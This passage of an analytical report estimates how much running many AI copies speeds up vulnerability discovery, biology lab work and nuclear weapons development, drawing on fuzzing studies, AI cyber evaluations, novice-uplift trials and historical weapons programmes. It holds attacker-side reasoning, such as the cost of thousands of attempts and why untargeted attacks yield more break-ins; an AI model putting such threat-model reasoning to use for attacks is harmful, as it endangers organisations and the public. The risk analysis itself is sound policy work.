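| 32 | 45 minutes | 25 |
| 256 | 6 minutes | 28 |
| 1,024 | 84 seconds | 30 |

After ten doublings, from one machine to 1,024, the search finds the original 20 flaws about a thousand times as fast, but a full day of searching finds only ten more, and only one of those comes from adding the last 512 machines.

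This happens because some flaws are far easier to trigger than others. If one input in a thousand triggers the easiest flaw, one in two thousand the next, one in four thousand the one after that, and so on, then each doubling of the number of inputs tried finds about one more flaw. Böhme and Falk simulated a thousand flaws with a similar spread of difficulty and got almost the same pattern as in their real data.

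The two results don't conflict. A single machine would need 1,024 days to find all 30 flaws in the example, so the larger group is still 1,024 times faster for anyone who needs all 30. In the growth equation, this corresponds to a research exponent, λ, of 1 combined with very strong depletion. An attacker may need only a few machines to find any flaw in a program that nobody has tested, but in heavily tested software each new flaw takes much more machine time to find.

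The λ of 1 is a best case. Böhme and Falk took recordings of real runs and divided the times by the number of machines, instead of running hundreds of machines at once. This assumes that every machine can immediately use what the others have learned. In a small trial with real parallel runs, 32 fuzzers that didn't share their useful inputs did not do much better than 32 that learned nothing from their own results. On some programs, extra machines also helped less than the rule predicts. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight did.

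### Do AI models follow the same rule?

Unlike a fuzzer, an AI model can read the code it is testing and reason about it, but tests of AI models show a similar pattern. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and the security company Irregular let models use many more tokens than usual on cybersecurity exercises. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the tokens allowed per attempt raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

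The explanation is probably also similar. The exercises vary widely in difficulty, so each doubling brings another portion of them within reach. But AISI measured the effect of longer attempts at problems it knew had solutions, not how many unknown flaws more copies would find.

A model's understanding of code could weaken the rule. A flaw that random inputs would trigger once in a trillion tries may be obvious to a careful reader. Improving the searcher also raises the chance of success on every attempt, which adding machines can't do. Security researchers who discussed Böhme and Falk's results online made the same point about fuzzers, and one of them thought better methods could reduce the resources needed to find a flaw by orders of magnitude.

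Shared blind spots could make the rule more severe. A fuzzer makes random choices, so it has some chance, however small, of finding almost any flaw its inputs can reach. But copies of one AI model may all overlook the same mistake, just as extra agents in the apple-picking model can't reach the higher branches. Anthropic ran its model Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, so most runs added nothing new. They may have repeated other runs' findings or found nothing at all.

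An established criminal group could easily afford to run this many attempts. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a thousand would cost around $10,000.

### Longer attempts or more of them

The best-known measurements of AI in cybersecurity mainly test what happens when each attempt is longer, not when more copies run at once.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that models solved about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens per attempt, and a few tasks needed up to 50 million. AISI also estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing tasks that would take about 14 hours.

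Tasks that take people longer also take AI agents more tokens, even when AISI counts only the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task. An agent needs roughly thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Individual tasks vary widely, and AISI has checked the relationship only for cybersecurity and software engineering.

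Twenty copies with 2.5 million tokens each would use as many tokens in total as one copy with 50 million, but if a task needs 50 million tokens of sequential work, all twenty would run out long before finishing it. Parallel copies are more useful when a single copy has enough tokens to finish the task but doesn't succeed reliably.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt at a task with ten short attempts, each using a tenth as many tokens, and counted the ten as a success if any of them worked. On tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer, the long attempt succeeded 65.7% of the time and the ten short ones 72%. If run at the same time, the short attempts would also finish in about a tenth of the time.

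The advantage appeared only when the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens. With smaller budgets, each short attempt ended before it could make useful progress. The gain was even smaller in programming and advanced mathematics, at less than three percentage points. Newer models generally gained less than older ones, and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, ten short attempts at the command-line tasks did worse than a single long one.

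The comparison left out the cybersecurity tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks. On those tasks, McFadyen and colleagues could show only that all ten models were still improving as attempts reached 50 million tokens. A group that ran thousands of shorter attempts might therefore have missed some of the hardest solutions.

Very long attempts eventually become wasteful, however. AISI and Irregular divided the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes, and found that the cost per success fell at first as budgets grew, then rose. Once it starts rising, much of the extra money goes to agents that have already made a fatal mistake or chosen an approach that won't work. An attacker would do better to stop those agents and start new copies.

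### Getting through one network

AISI's hardest exercises resemble an operation against a single organisation. One of them, The Last Ones, is a simulated network in which an agent has to complete 32 steps. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Those 30 million tokens include everything the agent reads. Carlini's compiler-writing agents read about fourteen tokens for every one they wrote. If the same ratio applied here, the agent would write about 2 million tokens, which would take around 11 hours at 50 tokens a second. Running a thousand separate copies could make it much more likely that at least one succeeds, but that copy would still need most of those 11 hours.

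A failed attempt on a real network may alert the defenders, while one in an exercise only uses up tokens. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of getting in and a 5% chance of raising an alarm, after which the defenders shut the attacker out for good. The attacker would get in before raising an alarm about 29% of the time. Running more copies makes the attacker succeed or get shut out sooner, but it doesn't improve the odds if the defenders react immediately.

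The same copies could do far more damage if the attacker didn't care who the victim was. At those odds, attempts on a thousand organisations would produce about 290 break-ins. A criminal gang can therefore use thousands of copies more effectively than a spy agency that wants one ministry's files.

### The large searches of 2026

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes an automated search of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It reports that a single run confirmed 948 flaws and drafted a fix for each, for $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws in OpenAI Research*.

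Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that the agents identified 1,724 flaws in total. The tests showed that attackers could use 948 of them, or about 55%. These flaws let someone who already has limited access to a computer take full control of it. An outsider would still need another way in, which is one reason not to count each flaw as a complete attack.

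The price gives a rough idea of how much work the copies shared. If OpenAI's cyber model cost as much per written token as GPT-6 Astra, and all of the money paid for written text, $1.2 million would have bought 24 billion tokens. One instance writing 50 tokens a second would need about 15 years to produce that much, and a thousand instances would need less than six days. The true token count and times are probably lower, because some of the money also paid for text the agents read. The kernel consists of many thousands of files that agents can examine separately, so most of this work could be divided among instances.

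OpenAI also found that stronger models find more flaws. A capable model can sometimes succeed without many copies. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours, in an add-on that more than 40,000 websites use. Many small programs have probably never had a careful security review, and for those a thousand copies would mostly add throughput.

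Some of the flaws that AI finds are serious. Google's analysis found that flaws discovered by AI were more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's computer, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*. Part of the difference may arise because people ask AI to look for serious flaws, which worry companies most.

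*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws made public in 2026 had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. The count includes flaws that people found without AI. It also leaves out flaws still waiting for a fix or a second look, so it may depend as much on how fast people can process reports as on how fast AI can find flaws.

### Defenders run copies too

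The companies and volunteers who maintain software can search it with the same models attackers use, and they often find the same flaws. In The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, a security official at the Open Source Security Foundation says roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates and blames AI. A third of the flaws OpenAI found in its Linux search were already under public discussion, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*. The overlap suggests that an attacker searching popular software will often find flaws that others have already found.

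The large amount of computing needed to find each new flaw can favour defenders who search first and fix everything they find, because attackers can't use a flaw once it is fixed. Böhme and Falk give an example in which Google fuzzes its software on 2.5 million machines for a month, then fixes the five critical flaws it finds. An attacker who then runs the same fuzzer on 5 million machines for a month has at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical flaw. Even with 250 million machines, the attacker should expect to find no more than five.

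But the defenders do have to fix every flaw, and that has been the slow part. In its account of Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that more than 99% of the flaws it had found had not yet been fixed. An attacker with a similar model could have found many of the same flaws.

Somebody has to check that a flaw is real and that it matters before fixing it. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. In the project described in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed every finding by hand because AI models that are good at finding flaws also raise many false alarms. The engineers reproduced each problem, removed duplicates and judged its severity before telling the maintainers.

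Attackers can skip much of this work. They don't care whether somebody else has reported a flaw as long as it still works, and they don't need to know how serious it is in every situation. If a computer can test whether the flaw works, they can discard false alarms with little effort. A maintainer who receives a hundred reports has to look at all of them, while an attacker can stop at the first success. If defenders use more copies to search for flaws, they may therefore only lengthen the maintainers' queue, unless they also add copies to check and repair what they find.

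Fixes also have to reach users. Companies test a fix before installing it because a faulty one can shut down a bank or hospital. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly update in July. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with the flaws that Mythos found. Canonical, which publishes a widely used version of Linux, moved to a two-week update cycle, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

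Rushing to install fixes may cause outages. Hendrix and Faler thought it might be partly to blame for the outages that hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US agencies in November. The timing alone is weak evidence, though, because outages have many other causes.

These delays mean that the same copies can speed up the two sides by very different amounts. Suppose either side needs 30 days to find a flaw, and the defenders need another 60 days to check it, fix it and get the fix installed. If parallel copies cut the search to one day for both, the defenders finish in 61 days instead of 90, about 1.5 times as fast, while the attacker finds the flaw 30 times as fast. An attacker who starts searching at the same time as the defenders still has 60 days to use the flaw, but can now expect many more flaws to be open at any one time.

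A defender who starts a month earlier gains an advantage, because half of the repair time has already passed when the attacker starts searching. Leading AI companies can provide this head start by giving maintainers access to a new model before the public. The head start helps less if attackers can steal the model, or if a downloadable model matches it before most users have installed the fixes.

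Publishing a fix can also help attackers by revealing that older versions of the program have a flaw. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into working attacks before most users had updated. The faster attackers can do this, the more the outcome depends on how long users take to install the fix, and more searching for flaws can't change that delay.

Extra computing power may also help less with investigating attacks than with carrying them out. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), more spending raised the success rate on offensive problems but brought no meaningful improvement on defensive ones, where agents investigated records of an intrusion. Claude Opus 4.8 got the best defensive score at a lower cost than some weaker runs. The study covered only one kind of defensive work and measured spending, not the number of copies. Defenders who search their own code should gain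 as much from extra copies as attackers do.

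## How much do they speed up work that needs a biology laboratory?

An AI agent looking for a software flaw can often test its idea in seconds. A biologist may have to order materials, make what the experiment needs, grow cells and wait for them to respond before finding out whether an idea works. Thousands of AI copies can produce ideas much faster than one copy, but they don't make the cells grow any faster.

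### The design-build-test cycle

People who engineer biology, for instance to make a better enzyme for washing powder, usually work in rounds called *design-build-test cycles*. In each round, they design some candidates, make them in a laboratory and measure how each one performs. They then use the results to design the next set.

AI copies can divide the design work and much of the analysis among themselves. But building and testing require equipment, materials and waiting time, and each new round of designs depends on the results of the previous round.

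Suppose a team needs six cycles to get the enzyme it wants. Each cycle takes eight weeks, including one week of thinking, so the project takes 48 weeks. If unlimited AI copies did all the thinking instantly, each cycle would still take seven weeks, and the project would take 42 weeks. That is a speed-up of only 1.14 times, the maximum under Amdahl's law when seven-eighths of the work can't be divided among them.

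Copies save much more time if their designs are good enough to reduce the number of cycles:

| | Cycles | Weeks per cycle | Total weeks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original project | 6 | 8 | 48 | 1 |
| Thinking takes no time | 6 | 7 | 42 | 1.14 |
| Better designs also halve the number of cycles | 3 | 7 | 21 | 2.3 |
| The laboratory also works twice as fast | 3 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 4.6 |

Extra copies might halve the number of cycles by reading more of the literature, simulating more candidates and analysing each set of results in several ways. A single copy of a better model might do the same. The gain in the last row comes from better equipment, which no number of copies can replace.

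### Testing more candidates at once

A laboratory can also put many candidates into the same cycle. In this example, a cycle takes seven weeks however many candidates it includes, and the team learns nothing from the ones that fail.

| Candidates tested per cycle | Chance that each one works | Average time to first success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 500 | 39 weeks |
| 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 8 weeks |
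| 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 7 weeks |
| 100 | 1 in 50 | 8 weeks |

If a laboratory can test only 100 candidates, having AI copies propose 10,000 designs instead of 100 helps only if they can tell which are the most promising. Choosing well enough to raise each design's chance of success from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50 would save as much time as making the laboratory ten times larger. But the copies would have to choose before anyone had tested the designs. In the mathematics experiments described earlier, models were much better at producing a right answer than at identifying it without a checker.

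Even with perfect choices and unlimited space, the first success takes seven weeks.

### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds automated laboratories, published the results of connecting GPT-5 to laboratory robots. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, robots in Boston carried them out, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. The aim was to make proteins more cheaply without growing living cells, by mixing DNA with protein-making machinery from cells and many other ingredients. After six rounds, a gram of the test protein cost $422, about 40% less than the previous best of $698.

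Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the six rounds took six months and covered 29,527 different mixtures. The last three rounds took two months. Most reactions ran for about 20 hours, so six rounds of reactions add up to about five days.

Much of the remaining time probably went on practical work. People prepared the ingredients and loaded them into the machines. They changed some of the solutions so that the robots could measure them more accurately, bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the cell extract. Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the robots' programs. More copies of GPT-5 could have helped with the programs but not with most of the rest. A laboratory that finished each round in a week would have taken six weeks in total and been more than four times as fast, without any extra AI.

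GPT-5 was already producing more designs than the laboratory needed. Smith and colleagues had it generate about twice the target number because some failed an automatic check of whether the robots could carry them out. In the first three rounds, another AI model acting as a senior scientist scored the designs to help choose which to run. The best mixtures came from high-scoring and low-scoring designs alike, and results kept improving in two later rounds that chose designs at random. The extra reviewing therefore made no obvious difference, although the team didn't test this conclusively.

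It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's reasoning. From the fourth round, GPT-5 had internet access, data-analysis tools and a paper describing the previous best recipe. The laboratory had also just improved the DNA and cell extract. Sequoia Capital's interview with Ginkgo's Jason Kelly, *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, credits the result to running experiments around the clock and sharing data across a hundred hypotheses at once, not to GPT-5 being smarter than scientists. Kelly has a commercial reason to emphasise the laboratory, but this explanation fits the published record, in which the robots tested an average of nearly 5,000 mixtures per round.

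The problem suited automation unusually well because the test protein glows, so a machine could measure how much of it each mixture had made. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, it made only six in large enough amounts to show up clearly on a standard test. OpenAI acknowledged that people with laboratory experience still had to handle materials and improve procedures.

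### Designing new proteins

Better designs could save more time than faster thinking, and AI has made progress in designing proteins. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular target in the body, so a common first step is to find a protein that binds to it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that general-purpose models designed proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026).

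If each design has an 11% chance of binding and the results are independent, testing twenty gives a 90% chance that at least one will bind. A laboratory that wants only one binding protein can test that many in a single round, so it has little use for thousands of extra designs. But 11% is an average, and the rate may be much lower for a difficult target. In that case, extra AI copies could help if they found better designs, or if the laboratory had room to test more designs.

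Binding is also an early test. A medicine has to be safe, stable and possible to manufacture, and checking each takes further experiments, some on animals. If AI cuts the search for a binding protein from a year to a month, a ten-year project still takes about nine years unless the later stages speed up too.

### More ideas than experiments

For *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

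The survey covered many sciences, not just biology. It recruited people through online panels, so frequent AI users may have been overrepresented, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. A longer list of ideas can be useful, because it gives a laboratory more to choose from. But if hypotheses are already accumulating faster than laboratories can test them, running more AI copies to produce hypotheses will mostly lengthen the list.

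Scientists also spend some of the time AI saves them checking its work. Mihai Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says that the biggest question research agents raise for policymakers and funders is how to validate AI-generated ideas.

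Extra copies would be more useful if they could reliably choose which experiment to run next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a study by a startup, tested this using 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. Agents saw what the scientists had known at the time and had to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

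The criteria reflected what each laboratory had decided, which may not always have been the best choice. Each agent also tried each task only once, so the test doesn't show whether a group of copies would choose better. It does suggest that the experiments take most of the time. Astra typically took five minutes per decision and Opus about 35, a difference that hardly matters if the experiment takes seven weeks, though a bad choice could waste all seven.

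Misreading a result can also waste a cycle. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks because earlier tests relied on charts and images chosen for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work includes failed experiments, unclear images and contradictory observations. Several AI instances could check the same image, but if it is too unclear to interpret, someone has to repeat the experiment.

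### The Soviet anthrax transfer

Weapons programmes have struggled with laboratory work even when they had complete written instructions. In the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, an institute in Russia developed an anthrax weapon that a facility at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, was to produce. The facility received extensive protocols and samples but still took five years to produce the weapon.

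Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026), in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, uses this case to argue that people overestimate what AI can do for a weapons programme. The staff at Stepnogorsk couldn't fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the Russian institute joined them. They then needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to local equipment, conditions and skills, and the final weapon differed from the original.

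The argument depends on tacit knowledge, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes several kinds. An experienced scientist may do something essential without being aware of it. A team can have knowledge that no single member fully has, and much of it is lost when the team splits up. An organisation's habits also affect whether people learn from each other, which they tend to do poorly in secret programmes because these restrict who can talk to whom.

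Fitting the stages of a programme together is also difficult. Each stage needs different skills, and a failure at one can undo the earlier work. Both the American and Soviet programmes had contamination problems that they sometimes couldn't solve. Assessments limited to whether AI could help someone with the first stage therefore miss much of what has held programmes back.

The case gives a rough idea of how much time AI advice could save. If gaps in knowledge caused two of the five years of delay, and AI had filled them immediately, the transfer would still have taken three years, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Good advice might also have saved more time by reducing the number of experiments. Once one copy could give that advice, a thousand more would add little unless they had more laboratories to direct.

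This is a single case from a secretive bureaucracy, decades before modern AI or laboratory robots. The staff at Stepnogorsk were also trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale, so the case is a better guide to state programmes than to small groups. But it shows that a project with trained staff, samples and written protocols can still need years of work.

### Can a model put the skill into words?

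Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, writing for the research organisation RAND in 2025, argued that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. In their view, people can put much of this knowledge into words, and a model trained on enormous amounts of text can pass it on. A model can also answer questions when something goes wrong, which a written protocol can't.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists can explain one kind of tacit knowledge, but objects that there are others. Beginners can't tell when a model's advice is wrong, and even perfect instructions don't give them manual skill or adapt a procedure to a particular laboratory. Experts can judge the advice better, but they still have to test it.

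The two sides disagree partly about why beginners fail. A better model could help beginners a great deal if they mostly fail because nobody has told them the right thing to do, but much less if being told isn't enough. Knowledge tests alone can't settle this. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as METR (2026) recounts, but it was unclear whether a beginner could turn such answers into successful laboratory work.

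### Trials with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five laboratory tasks relevant to biological risk. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off.

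In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but hardly anyone in either group finished. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. AI users got further through the steps of most tasks, and they finished one task about six days sooner on average.

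A shortage of AI output doesn't seem to have held the participants back. Hong and colleagues could compare usage with success on only one task, and heavier users were not clearly more successful at it. The heaviest user went through about 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which one instance could write in under eight hours. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do laboratory work teaches things that a written answer can't.

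*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, supports Brent and McKelvey's side more than the headline result does. It reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task and found that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked. The original records suggested that 56 had planned the task correctly on a computer. Twelve people succeeded in the laboratory, which is 41% of the 29, roughly double the rate those records implied. The lower rate in the original records had made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

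Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes, even without extra copies, and coped better with badly worded questions. More copies of the 2025 models might have caught some errors by checking each other's answers, but they would probably have shared other errors. Most participants with a workable plan still failed in the laboratory.

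Tests done entirely on computers show much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. But the AI alone often did better than beginners using it. That is a reason to expect larger gains once agents can do the computer work without a beginner, although someone still has to do the physical work.

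The models have also improved since the 2025 trial. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, 2026) found that many older test questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real risks. Anthropic reported that, in a newer trial with 33 biologists, those using its Mythos Preview model wrote significantly better plans than those with only the internet, though none of the plans was fully workable. The biologists did no laboratory work, so the trial can't show whether AI would help experts more than beginners in carrying out a plan.

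More success in a laboratory trial would not translate directly into more attacks. Forecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. There is no track record for checking these judgements, and the same forecasters greatly overestimated the benefit the original trial would find.

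All these trials measure how much AI helps a person, not how much many copies speed up a project. A beginner advised by a thousand AI copies still does the laboratory work alone and can follow only one set of advice at a time. The trials are therefore most useful for judging whether someone could finish at all. To measure the speed-up, researchers would have to give the same laboratory ten agents, then a thousand, and compare how long a harmless project took.

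### What would change the picture

Robotic laboratories would let copies direct experiments without relying on a beginner to carry them out. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that these laboratories are currently used mostly for some chemistry experiments, that work involving animals is much harder to automate, and that the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Companies also run many of them as a service, so they can check customers and refuse suspicious work, though a government with its own robots would not face these checks.

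Cheaper automation wouldn't remove the other costs. Smith and colleagues found that ingredients and disposable supplies, not staff, made up most of the cost of their experiments. If each test uses $10 of materials, a million tests use $10 million of materials, however cheap the AI is. Extra copies are therefore more valuable for reducing the number of tests than for thinking of more things to test.

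Better simulation could have a larger effect than robots, because it would move testing onto computers, where thousands of copies can work at once. In the enzyme example, a simulation accurate enough to replace five of the six cycles would cut the project from 42 weeks to seven, not counting computing time. But simulating more complex biology takes more data, and much of that data has to come from experiments, so the first accurate simulation of a new system may have to wait until those experiments are done.

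A state programme could use many copies much better than a small group could, because it can give them laboratories, supplies and experienced staff. In the earlier example, going from 100 to 1,000 candidates per cycle cut the average wait from 39 weeks to eight. Copies could also help with some of the problems that slowed the Soviet programme, by recording what each team learned and sharing it with every other team. They could do less to capture knowledge that staff don't realise they have, at least until cameras and sensors recorded the work in enough detail.

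Governments can also lengthen the physical part of a secret programme. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends measures that interrupt learning and make the stages harder to fit together. Export controls, for example, can force a programme to combine equipment from different suppliers that doesn't work well together, so it has to run more experiments. The prospect of an inspection can make a programme stop work or move its equipment, even if the inspectors never find anything. Extra AI copies do little to offset such delays. Two extra cycles would add 16 weeks to the original enzyme project, and still 14 weeks if unlimited copies did all the thinking.

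## How much do they speed up the development of nuclear and chemical weapons?

The time that AI copies can save in developing nuclear or chemical weapons depends on how much of the work is thinking. A country that wants its first nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and usually has to build large plants to produce it. Copies could help design the plants and the weapon, but they can't build them. Chemical weapons need much less industry, and a religious cult made one in the 1990s.

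### Where the Manhattan Project's money and time went

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States, officially began in August 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total cost by the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion. Most of it went to two sites that produced material:

| Part of the project | Cost | Share of total |
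|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (enriched uranium) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |

The rest paid for raw materials, heavy water and overheads. Wellerstein (2013) reports in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that the workforce peaked at 125,310 people in June 1944, of whom at most a couple of thousand were at Los Alamos. Because so many workers quit or were replaced, he estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb by August 1945. If AI copies had done all the research and design for free, the project would have cost only about 8% less.

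However, cost is a poor guide to how long each part took, because design and production happened at the same time. Lenfle (2011) recounts in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* that the uranium bomb's design was well advanced by July 1944, but the plants were still having trouble enriching enough uranium. The bomb wasn't ready until the following summer, so designing it faster would have saved no time.

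Faster thinking might have helped more with the plutonium bomb. Los Alamos had put most of its effort into a design that turned out not to work with plutonium. Scientists discovered the problem when the first reactor-made sample arrived in April 1944, and confirmed it by July. They then needed about seven months to finish a different design. AI copies could have divided some of the calculations among themselves, but they would still have had to wait for the sample before they could measure it.

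Missing measurements also made planning difficult. In October 1942, the project's director, General Leslie Groves, asked scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material each bomb would need. They told him their estimate was correct within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

The Soviet bomb project is a rough test of how much time a country saves when others have done much of the thinking. Spies had given the Soviets much of the American design by 1945, but they didn't test a bomb until 1949. Wellerstein cites estimates that the Soviet project used about 600,000 people, slightly more than the American one. The stolen information probably prevented some mistakes, but the project still needed an enormous industrial effort.

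### Several routes at once

In 1942, the Manhattan Project had five possible methods for producing fissile material, and each looked likely to cost about $100 million. James Conant, one of its leaders, warned that dropping some of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Experts changed their minds several times about which method was most promising, and four of the five eventually went into production.

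In 1961, the economist Richard Nelson used the example of a new fighter aircraft to explain when parallel routes are worthwhile. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another 20 months and $50 million to finish. Otherwise the design is a poor one that takes another 50 months and $100 million. If several prototypes are ready at once, the air force finishes the best. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, adds the option of trying up to three prototypes one after another. Under these assumptions, the averages are:

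| Prototypes | Time to a finished aircraft | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three, one after another | 65.7 months | $80.4 million |
| One | 58 months | $90 million |
| Two at once | 50.8 months | $88 million |
| Three at once | 46.5 months | $90.8 million |
| Four at once | 43.9 months | $96.5 million |

Building four prototypes makes the project about 1.3 times as fast as building one, and costs 7% more. Building two is faster and cheaper than building one, because the air force is less likely to be left with a poor design that is expensive to finish. But even a hundred prototypes couldn't bring the time below 40 months, since a good design still takes 20 months to prototype and 20 to finish. Lenfle reports that economists at the research organisation RAND found little benefit from going beyond three or four parallel attempts.

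In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel routes most clearly when the advance is large, nobody knows which route is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. AI copies make it very cheap to explore routes on paper, but in 1942 the Manhattan Project had to build hugely expensive plants to find out which routes worked. A state starting today has less need to try them all, because it already knows that several work.

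One good idea did speed up the physical work. For nearly two years, the project's leaders treated the methods of enriching uranium as competing alternatives. In June 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, suggested using a method they had passed over to partly enrich the uranium before it went to the other plants. They had a new plant running by early 1945 and eventually used three methods in sequence. Thousands of AI copies looking for such combinations might have suggested this a year earlier. Somebody would still have had to pick it out from many worse suggestions and then build the plant.

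### Three physicists and a paper design

In spring 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment. The laboratory asked two young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon using only public information, and a third joined the following year. They finished in April 1967, after about three person-years of work, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2025).

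One of the physicists, David Dobson, later recalled hearing from a senior Livermore researcher that the weapon would have produced an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, is more sceptical. Censors removed most of the technical evaluation from the published report, and in what remains, Livermore's reviewers warn that the physicists were too confident about the size of the explosion. So there is no public proof that the design would have worked.

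Even if the design would have worked, it was all the physicists had. Livermore's report estimated that a plant to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff. The National Security Archive still considers access to material the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

The experiment also suggests that design doesn't need a huge number of AI copies. Three person-years is about 6,000 hours of work. A single capable instance, working nonstop at six times human speed, would finish it in about six weeks. A thousand copies might finish in days, but saving those weeks would hardly matter to a country that needs years to produce the material.

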